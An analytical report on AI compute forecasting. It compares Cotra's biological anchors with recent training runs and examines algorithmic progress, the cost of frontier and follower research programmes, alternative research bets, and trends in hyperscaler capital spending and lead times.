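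According to Sarma and colleagues, compute-based models now generally centre on the 2030s.

Three older criticisms of Cotra's forecast look different in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought the brain's computation was not useful evidence about machines, and that some new approach would arrive and make the calculations irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such approach has appeared, but he was right that 2050 was too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs that Cotra had looked at only briefly. He mainly meant the falling price of chips, but he also mentioned algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the problem. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, complained in 2022 that Cotra made the forecast too confident by using single values for chip prices and algorithmic progress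 instead of ranges.

The anchors are strange, but Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping all but the medium-horizon one barely changes the estimates, because the very high and very low ones cancel out.

Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 scaling law could raise or lower Cotra's estimates. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, 270 times Cotra's number of data points, which would raise all three neural-network anchors. But the law also implies that a smaller model trained on more data can match a larger one. One reader of Cotra's 2022 update argued that brains had to be large because an animal has only one lifetime to learn. Developers can collect more data instead, so they might not need a model the size of a brain.

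### Where the largest runs stand

Cotra estimated the computation of a human lifetime at 10²⁴ FLOP, then multiplied that figure by 1,000. Google's PaLM passed the raw figure in 2022. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the raw figure and half the multiplied one.

Cotra's anchors assume 2020 methods, however, so a fair comparison has to account for later improvements in algorithms. Grok 4's training run was equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms if algorithms improved 3× a year, or 4 × 10³⁰ if they improved 6× a year. Both figures are well above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ but below the short-horizon median of 10³¹. At Cotra's own slower rate of improvement, the run would be equivalent to only 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, below both medians.

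OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training compute of their leading 2026 models. If the compute used in the largest training run kept growing 5× a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, worth between 5 × 10³⁰ and 5 × 10³² FLOP in 2020 terms. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed such a run in about three months if it had done nothing else. The run would be close to the short-horizon median or well past it, but at least 60 times below the medium-horizon median.

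Systems from this range can do a great deal. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted the patches, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a machine-checked proof in October. Yet none of the six models that Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for an employee, and the economy is not growing ten times faster than it was.

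This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, though not decisive, because 10²⁸ was only the median of its distribution. It is not yet much evidence for or against the medium-horizon anchor, because nobody has trained a model with close to that much compute.

The comparison also suggests that Cotra's transformative model may be larger than necessary. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At human reading speed that is roughly 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, a ten-thousandth of what she assumed and about what her figures imply for a mouse's brain. In 2020 Cotra noted that her framework implied that the models of the time were much less capable than mice, which seemed plausible. It is much less plausible that K3.1 Pro is only about as capable as a mouse. Part of the explanation is that newer systems do long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes a lot of computation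 after training that her formula leaves out.

Astral Codex Ten instead argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because models can do tasks that take people seconds, are working through tasks that take hours, and still aren't AGI. But this argument relies on a model's time horizon, the length of task it can finish, whereas Cotra's effective horizon is how long it takes during training to find out whether a change to the model helped. Developers train models mostly to predict the next token, then on problems whose answers they can check fairly soon. If models trained this way can do a day's work, then short-term feedback teaches skills for long tasks better than Cotra feared, which makes the lower-compute anchors more likely.

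### Running new methods on old hardware

One way to measure an overhang is to fix a level of performance and find the oldest or weakest machine that could reach it with today's methods. The user Hippke did this for chess in *Measuring hardware overhang*, an August 2020 post on the discussion site LessWrong. Hippke estimated that the modern program Stockfish, running on a 486 home computer from 1994, would have played as well as the supercomputer Deep Blue. Better programs reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 100, equivalent to ten years of hardware progress. Hippke expected future algorithms to get 100 to 1,000 times more out of 2020 hardware.

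So the machines of 1994 could have run a world-champion program, but it is less clear that anybody could have written one then. Stockfish's developers improved it by having volunteers' computers play enormous numbers of test games, which would have been impossible in 1994. Hippke also found that chess programs built on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines than traditional ones do. In 2021 Paul Christiano asked how much of the apparent progress came from programmers fitting their engines to bigger computers. To the extent that it did, the new methods would help less on old computers.

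GPT-2 provides a similar measurement for the cost of training language models. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, estimated that training the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In July 2024 he reproduced it in 24 hours on eight H100s for $672. In January 2026 he reached the same level in three hours on the same kind of machine for about $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

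Much of that came from cheaper computing. Karpathy's 2024 run stayed close to the 2019 design, so the eightfold drop from 24 hours to three is a rough minimum for what better methods contributed. Over seven years, that is 1.3× a year. The 2024 run already benefited from better data, so the true gain from methods at this scale is higher than 1.3× a year, though below 2.5×. Even 2.5× is less than the 3× a year that most forecasters now assume.

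### Gains that appear only at scale

Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain. They removed the main innovations of those years from modern small models, one at a time, and measured how much computing each had saved. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. Those the team hadn't tested might contribute another factor of less than 10, which would put the total under 100.

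The team then trained models at a range of sizes and found that most innovations save about the same share of computation at every size. The transformer is different. Its predecessor, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time, and its loss falls more slowly as compute grows. If the loss of the older design falls as C^(−a) and that of the newer one as C^(−b), with b larger than a, then:

compute saved by the newer design ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

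Suppose, for illustration, that b is 1.25 times a. Then every 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage ten times larger. On a small computer, the advantage might barely justify using a transformer.

| Measurement | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 44× | 1.7× |
| Language models, earlier estimate, 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 2.5× |
| Language models at small scale, same years (Gundlach and colleagues) | under 100× | under 1.5× |
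| Language models at the largest scale, same years (Gundlach and colleagues) | 6,930× | 2.2× |
| Recent models across many benchmarks (cited by Genewein and colleagues) | – | about 6× |

The large-scale result is partly an extrapolation, because Gundlach's team could not afford to train frontier models with obsolete designs. Most of the 6,930× gain comes from the switch to transformers.

This weakens the claim that old hardware would have been enough if somebody had known the methods. A researcher sent back to 2012 with everything known in 2023 would have had transformers, whose main advantage appears on machines that did not yet exist. On 2012 computers, the knowledge would have given a gain of less than 100-fold, rather than 22,000-fold. The same applies less strongly to 2020, when GPT-3 was already trained at a large enough scale for transformers to show an advantage. A researcher sent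 back to that year would have gained more than in 2012, but less than today's developers gain at a thousand times GPT-3's scale.

It also means that compute and algorithms are not independent, although forecasts of effective compute multiply them as if they were. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from bigger budgets. If training runs stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

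### What all the world's chips could train

Roughly 53 million H100-equivalents will likely exist by the end of 2026. Together they could do 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. The table shows how long they would take to reach each anchor's median if all of them worked on a single training run. The last two columns allow for algorithmic progress since July 2020, about 1,100-fold at 3× a year or 95,000-fold at 6× a year.

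| Anchor | 2020 methods | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 days | 7 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Short horizon | 15 years | 5 days | 80 minutes |
| Genome | 4,500 years | 4 years | 17 days |
| Medium horizon | 45,000 years | 40 years | 6 months |
| Long horizon | 150 million years | 130,000 years | 1,600 years |
| Evolution | 150 billion years | 130 million years | 1.6 million years |

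Nobody could use all of these chips for one run, because they belong to many owners and are mostly used for other work. A developer with 5% of them would need 20 times as long. For the short-horizon anchor, that is about three months at 3× a year, or nearly two years at the 2.2× a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for the largest scale.

Existing chips are therefore enough to train a transformative model if it can learn what it needs from feedback over seconds or minutes. If it needs feedback over hours or days, they are enough only if algorithms have improved at close to the highest estimated rate and one project gets most of the world's supply. If it needs feedback over months or years, as in Cotra's cautious default, they fall short by a factor of more than a thousand.

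## What does a leading research programme cost, and could a smaller one succeed?

The largest known training runs have each cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Developing the models took more money than that, because the final run uses only a small part of a developer's research compute.

### Final runs and the work behind them

The best evidence concerns OpenAI in 2024. According to documents it showed investors, reported by The Information and The New York Times, the company's spending was $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference (running models for users). The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, which gives $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion for research and training compute together.

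Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI had paid for the final training runs of the models it released or announced over roughly the same period, allowing for the delay between training and release. Most of the total is for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo, the first reasoning models and various updates bring the total to about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the year's spending are partly forecasts.

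One company in one year might be unusual. In January 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose their research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train.

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
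|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the share to about 12%, but this figure is too low because the research total still includes the work of developing them.

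These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to find a bug. Even so, the cost of a named model is a poor guide to the cost of the programme that produced it. Grok 4's final run cost about $700 million. If xAI's spending followed the same pattern, the research behind the model would have cost between $3 billion and $7 billion.

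### Serving users and paying staff

Developers also use compute to serve customers, and the share used for this rises as their sales grow. OpenAI spent nearly three-quarters of its compute budget on research in 2024 but about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

| Developer and period | All compute | Research | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
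| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about $8 billion | about $8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $18.8 billion | not separated | not separated |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | about $50 billion | not separated | not separated |

The Anthropic figures for 2025 come from Epoch AI, which took the $4.1 billion from press reports and calculated the cost of serving users from a reported gross margin of 40%. The reports relied on the company's late projections, including revenue of $4.5 billion. Anthropic later disclosed revenue of $4.585 billion, so the projections were probably close.

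dpa's *OpenAI to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the $50 billion figure in court. If OpenAI splits that evenly between research and inference, as in 2025, it would spend $25 billion on research. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, cites a projection of $14.1 billion for inference in 2026, which would leave about $36 billion for research. That projection may be too low, since OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2026 nearly matched its revenue for all of 2025. If final training runs still take a tenth of research compute, OpenAI would spend $2.5 billion to $3.6 billion on them in 2026.

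Anthropic's filing for its share sale reports all compute and infrastructure spending as a single item. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts that spending at about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the third-quarter figure was 58% of revenue.

Those figures put some limits on research's share of compute spending. At 2025's gross margin, serving customers would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter, more than the whole compute bill, so serving must have become cheaper relative to revenue. If the margin rose to 60%, serving took $6.8 billion and research $3.1 billion. If research kept its 2025 share of compute, it took $5.9 billion. The compute bill included $5 billion for short-term contracts, which bought less computation per dollar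 than usual. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing as saying that these contracts cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones.

Staff are the other large expense. MiniMax spent 15% of its total on staff and 45% on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. For Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 59% in the first half of that year. Anthropic spent $2.9 billion, or 30% of its 2025 total, on staff and everything else apart from compute.

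OpenAI's staff may cost more than that pattern suggests. The company spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Research compute accounts for only about $8 billion of that $19 billion. Pay, much of it in shares, is probably the largest part of the rest, though the published figures do not show this. The spending categories also mix different kinds of cost. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, lowered their estimate of OpenAI's sales and marketing costs after finding that it included the computing used to serve free users.

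Staff and compute costs are becoming harder to separate, because researchers now delegate work to AI agents. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

### Why following costs less

A leading developer has to find out which ideas work. If it tries ten changes to its training method and two help, a rival that learns which two can skip the other eight experiments. The rival might learn this from published papers, rumours, departing employees or the behaviour of the finished model. Sometimes knowing that a result is possible is enough, because researchers then know where to keep trying.

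A follower also benefits from waiting, since chips and methods improve in the meantime. A rough formula combines the two savings:

follower's cost = (s × experiments + final runs) ÷ g^t

Here s is the share of the leader's experiments that the follower must repeat, g is the factor by which the cost of a fixed result falls each year, and t is how many years behind the follower is. The yearly gains used earlier, 1.49× for chips and 3× for algorithms, multiply to give a g of about 4.5, so a six-month delay roughly halves the cost. In OpenAI's 2024 programme, experiments cost about $4.5 billion and final runs $0.5 billion. A follower six months behind would pay about $450 million if it had to repeat a tenth of the experiments, and $1.3 billion if it had to repeat half.

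Nobody has measured s directly. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, because they can skip experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. If OpenAI's ratio is typical of a leader, the figures imply that MiniMax repeated about a third of the usual experimentation and Z.ai about three-quarters. By the formula, MiniMax would need $1 billion and Z.ai $1.9 billion to reproduce OpenAI's $5 billion programme six months later. Denain and Wu considered the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error margins.

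### What DeepSeek and Moonshot spent

The most famous low figure comes from DeepSeek, which belongs to a hedge fund. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, the company gave a training cost of $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million H800-hours at an assumed $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to meet American export rules. Meta had used about 31 million H100-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which was released five months before V3 and was no better than it on most tests. DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000 for the further training that turned V3 into its reasoning model, R1.

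The V3 report stated that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total, although DeepSeek shared them with the hedge fund. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost expected from the normal pace of improvement. He was writing about a competitor and arguing for tighter controls on its chip supply, but his arithmetic is reasonable. At a g of 4.5, a delay of seven to ten months cuts costs by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5.

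Moonshot AI has disclosed less about its costs. In November 2025 CNBC reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train. The company replied that the figure was not official and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it was research and experiments. The figure is plausible for the main training run alone. K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That requires 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $4.1 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

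The same calculation gives a rough cost for its much larger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses 104 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, the run took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $26 million. If Moonshot's final runs take the same share of research compute as those of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the whole programme cost between $115 million and $270 million. That is less than 2% of what OpenAI is likely to spend on research compute in 2026.

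### Distillation

Followers can save more by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many problems and trains its own model to reproduce the good answers. Its model does not have to find a successful line of reasoning by trial and error, because the examples already contain it.

DeepSeek measured the benefit in its 2025 paper on R1. Its researchers trained one copy of Qwen-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, by large-scale trial and error on problems with checkable answers. It solved 47% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition. They trained another copy on examples that R1 had written, with no trial and error, and it solved 73%. The team still concluded that going beyond what existing models can do may require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

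Distillation also depends on how capable the student model already is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters initially rated the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but closer testing showed that the models had learned to imitate its confident style and had gained little accuracy on tasks their training examples did not cover. Using a better base model helped more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers. A follower therefore still has to pay for a large pretraining run or start from a model somebody else has released.

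Buying the examples is cheap. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long, the answers would cost about $520,000 at Anthropic's current price of $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. Answers ten times as long would cost $5.2 million, under 4% of what MiniMax spent on research compute. However, Anthropic's terms forbid this use, and developers can block accounts or hide their models' reasoning, the most useful part of each example.

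### Could a follower get there alone?

If the best open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, a follower could have AGI within a year of the leader for much less money. But that gap is measured between released models, so a leader that keeps its best system private could be further ahead.

A follower that lost its leader would have no stronger model to distil and no successful rival to show which experiments to skip, so s in the formula would rise to 1. It would then have to pay for the full programme itself, which could take many years on Moonshot's apparent budget.

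Followers can do original work. DeepSeek invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts and a cheaper form of trial-and-error training, and other developers adopted both. Followers can also reproduce a new kind of model quickly. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, although OpenAI had not published its method. But OpenAI had already shown that long chains of reasoning were worth paying for. Without that demonstration, DeepSeek might still have reached the same result, since several groups were working on the idea, but probably later.

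Selling a cheaper version of what leaders offer brings in little money for growth. For each dollar of expenses in 2025, Z.ai earned 9 cents, MiniMax 17 cents and Anthropic 46 cents. A small follower that wanted to take the lead would need patient investors, a rich parent company or a government.

### The case for a different method

Some well-known researchers think that the leading developers are spending most of their money on an approach that will not reach general intelligence. If these researchers are right, a small group with a better idea could overtake the large ones. There is some historical support for this, since two major advances needed little hardware. Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, which began the current era of deep learning, on two gaming graphics cards in 2012. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper, trained their largest model on eight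 graphics processors in three and a half days.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeCun argues that text is too narrow a source for learning about the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly 2 megabytes a second, has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens has processed about as much data, yet the child understands objects and movement far better. He also argues that a model that writes one token at a time is bound to make mistakes. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.001, a 10,000-token answer would almost never be right.

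*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out his alternative, a system that learns to predict a summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel or word. This lets it ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of individual leaves. To act, it predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses the one that would bring it closest to a goal. Meta built a version called V-JEPA 2 in 2025, while LeCun was still there. It learned from more than a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then make a robot arm pick up and place unfamiliar objects in a new laboratory 65% to 80% of the time. This is impressive for so little robot data, but a long way from general intelligence.

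The argument about errors now looks weak. It assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, but reasoning models often detect a mistake and backtrack. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis required a long chain of correct steps. The comparison with a child is harder to settle. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to reason, so vision cannot be essential to reasoning. But children learn physical skills from much less varied experience than a language model gets, and success in mathematics does not explain that difference away.

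Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling carry particular weight because he had argued for it since 2017. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that November, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, but with bigger computers. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who excels at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice but will do less well afterwards than a talented student who practised for 100. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years.

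He also disputed that his company was badly outspent. Larger rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many products, so he thought the difference in compute for basic research was smaller than it looked. The spending figures only partly support him, since OpenAI's research compute for 2025 alone cost more than twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Safe Superintelligence had not released a model at the time of the interview, so outsiders could not judge its results.

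François Chollet, a former Google engineer, wants researchers to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. This is how he defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With enough training data, a developer can get a high score on a known task, so by his definition the score alone is weak evidence of intelligence. To test the ability to learn, he designed ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In January 2025 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, started a laboratory called Ndea. It aims to build systems that write a short program to explain each new problem, using a neural network to guide the search for that program. They did not announce its funding at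 the launch.

Small systems have done surprisingly well on Chollet's puzzles. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. It solved 45% of the first ARC set and 8% of the harder second one, ahead of several language models thousands of times larger, and took only a few days to train on four H100s. But it can only solve the kind of puzzle it was trained on. Large models then improved much faster, and the developers who scale passed a test that Chollet had designed to expose their weakness. Leading systems scored in the low single digits on the second set when it appeared in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85% in February 2026. Chollet can reply that they used far more training and computation than a person needs, and he has since helped to produce a third set, made of interactive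 games.

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, made the smallest bet when he founded Keen Technologies in 2022 with $20 million. He thinks the program for an AGI may need only tens of thousands of lines of code, few enough for one person to write, and that perhaps half a dozen key ideas are missing. He bases this partly on the fact that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, which also inspired Cotra's genome anchor. In May 2025 he demonstrated a robot that watches an Atari game through a camera, moves a real joystick and learns as it plays. The work is still limited to simple games, but it was designed to study learning under realistic delays, where many methods that work in simulation fail.

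The table shows how much computing these groups could rent if they spent all their known funding on H100s at October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour.

| Organisation | Known funding | H100s for one year | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen Technologies | $20 million | 830 | 0.1 |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | 43,000 | 5 |
| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion | 125,000 | 16 |

Even Keen could afford to train GPT-3 more than 30 times, so all three can test ideas at the scale at which AlexNet and the transformer first succeeded.

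### The reply from those who scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of trial-and-error learning, gave the standard reply in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that could use more computation overtook methods built on human knowledge. Sutton doesn't think large language models will reach general intelligence, because they learn mostly from human text instead of their own experience, though the essay is often read as an endorsement of them. He has worked with Carmack at Keen since 2023. His argument favours methods that improve with more compute, without specifying which one.

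A more practical objection is that a small group may not recognise a good idea when it has one. The transformer's advantage, for example, grows with compute, so a small enough experiment could have missed it. On the other hand, the original transformer was trained on eight processors and beat the best translation systems of its day. Some important ideas do show their value in small experiments, and the small programmes depend on the missing ideas doing so too.

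A small group would also have to keep its lead. Other developers caught up with OpenAI's reasoning models within a few months, and a large developer that copied a small group's idea could immediately run it on a hundred times as many chips. The small group could keep its method secret, but it would still need much more compute if the method required a large training run.

Anthropic shows how a small programme can get that compute. It raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021, and in 2023 it spent $433 million on compute, according to You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That was less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute a year later. Customers have since paid for most of Anthropic's growth. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it had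 used only about $10 billion of investors' money. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and were scaling a method they already knew worked. A group with an untested method has to rely on investors' money until it has something to sell.

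## How long can spending on computing power keep rising?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the growth of their computing power depends on how much a few larger firms are willing to build. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. That equals about 2.4% of US GDP, although they spend some of it abroad.

### Capital expenditure in 2026 and 2027

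The forecasts below are the companies' own, collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | 2026 forecast, made in January | 2026 forecast, made in October | Spent July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
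| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |

The quarter's total was 84% higher than a year earlier. Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google also plans a large increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably reach $1 trillion together.

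The market research firm TrendForce also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies: ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects the nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, about double the 2025 total, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. A year earlier, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast little more than half as much for 2026, for the same group without ByteDance. Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 also rose, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, as The Next Web reported.

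Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* reports that the largest cloud companies spent $97 billion in 2020, $154 billion in 2023 and $777 billion in 2026, growth of about 1.7× a year since 2023. The consensus forecast rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Analysts as a group therefore expect growth to almost stop after 2027, but they badly underestimated spending in 2026, so their forecast is weak evidence about spending in 2029.

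### How much of the increase is higher prices

A dollar of capital spending buys less of some components than it did in 2025. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), TrendForce estimated that the contract price of server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and would rise roughly another 270% in 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), TrendForce expects sales of AI servers to grow by more than 90% in 2027, to nearly $920 billion, but the number shipped to grow by only 36%. The average AI server would then cost about 40% more, partly because it would be more powerful and partly because memory would be more expensive.

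TrendForce put memory at 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These shares look too high. 68% of $1.5 trillion is about $1 trillion, nearly as much as TrendForce expects the whole world to spend on servers that year. Advance payments to memory makers might explain some of the discrepancy. But memory's share is surely rising. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the fast memory attached to AI chips makes up 63% of the cost of their components, up from 52% in early 2024.

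Computing power is still growing faster than spending, because each generation of chips provides more computing per dollar. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. That is slower than in 2025, when capacity tripled, even though budgets have nearly doubled.

### How far the leading developers' share can grow

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than the world's. It could do this because it began with a small share of the chips and took a larger one each year. If a group of developers starts with a share s of the world's compute, and its stock grows by a factor a each year while the world's grows by a factor b, then:

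share after t years = s × (a/b)^t

Epoch AI's example of two developers going from 20% to about 80% in five years uses a = 4 and b = 3. The table applies the formula to the shares at the end of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of running chips and the five best-supplied developers had 38%. It shows when each group would be using every AI chip in the world.

| Group, growing 4× a year | World's stock grows 3× a year | World's stock grows 2.6× a year |
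|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | end of 2031 | end of 2029 |
| Five best-supplied developers | spring 2029 | spring 2028 |

Developers will reach this limit before those dates because other users will continue to bid for chips. If those users kept half the chips, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach their limit between early 2028 and mid-2029.

OpenAI's plans imply slower growth in its data-centre capacity. Epoch AI notes that the company expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in the previous two years. More efficient chips would make computing power grow faster than capacity in gigawatts.

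Once the leaders can no longer increase their share of the world's computing power, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Fourfold annual growth would then require the whole industry to quadruple its purchases of computing power every year. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.49× a year, capital expenditure would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, or more than 6% of world output. Epoch AI thinks that is possible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

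Progress would continue even if budgets stopped growing, because the industry would still add new chips every year, each batch better than the last. A developer could also keep enlarging its biggest training run for a year or two by cutting back on experiments, since final training runs have taken only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. But running fewer experiments would mean fewer new ideas later.

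### Lead times

Money does not turn into computing power at once. The lead time is the delay between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it, and it grows with the size of the order. Epoch AI estimated it for increasingly large investments by a single developer:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
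| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre with its own power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A cloud company can rent out a few thousand chips within days because they are already installed. A buyer who wants tens of thousands has to negotiate and wait for delivery, and hundreds of thousands require a new building and a connection to a power supply. Beyond that, the chips themselves run short. A chipmaker that wants to expand waits 12 to 18 months for machines from ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the critical equipment, then needs time to install them and raise the share of working chips to a profitable level. A new factory takes about three years to build,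 and permits can add to that time.

These are typical figures, and projects vary widely. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus site in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion data centre, at over 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years.
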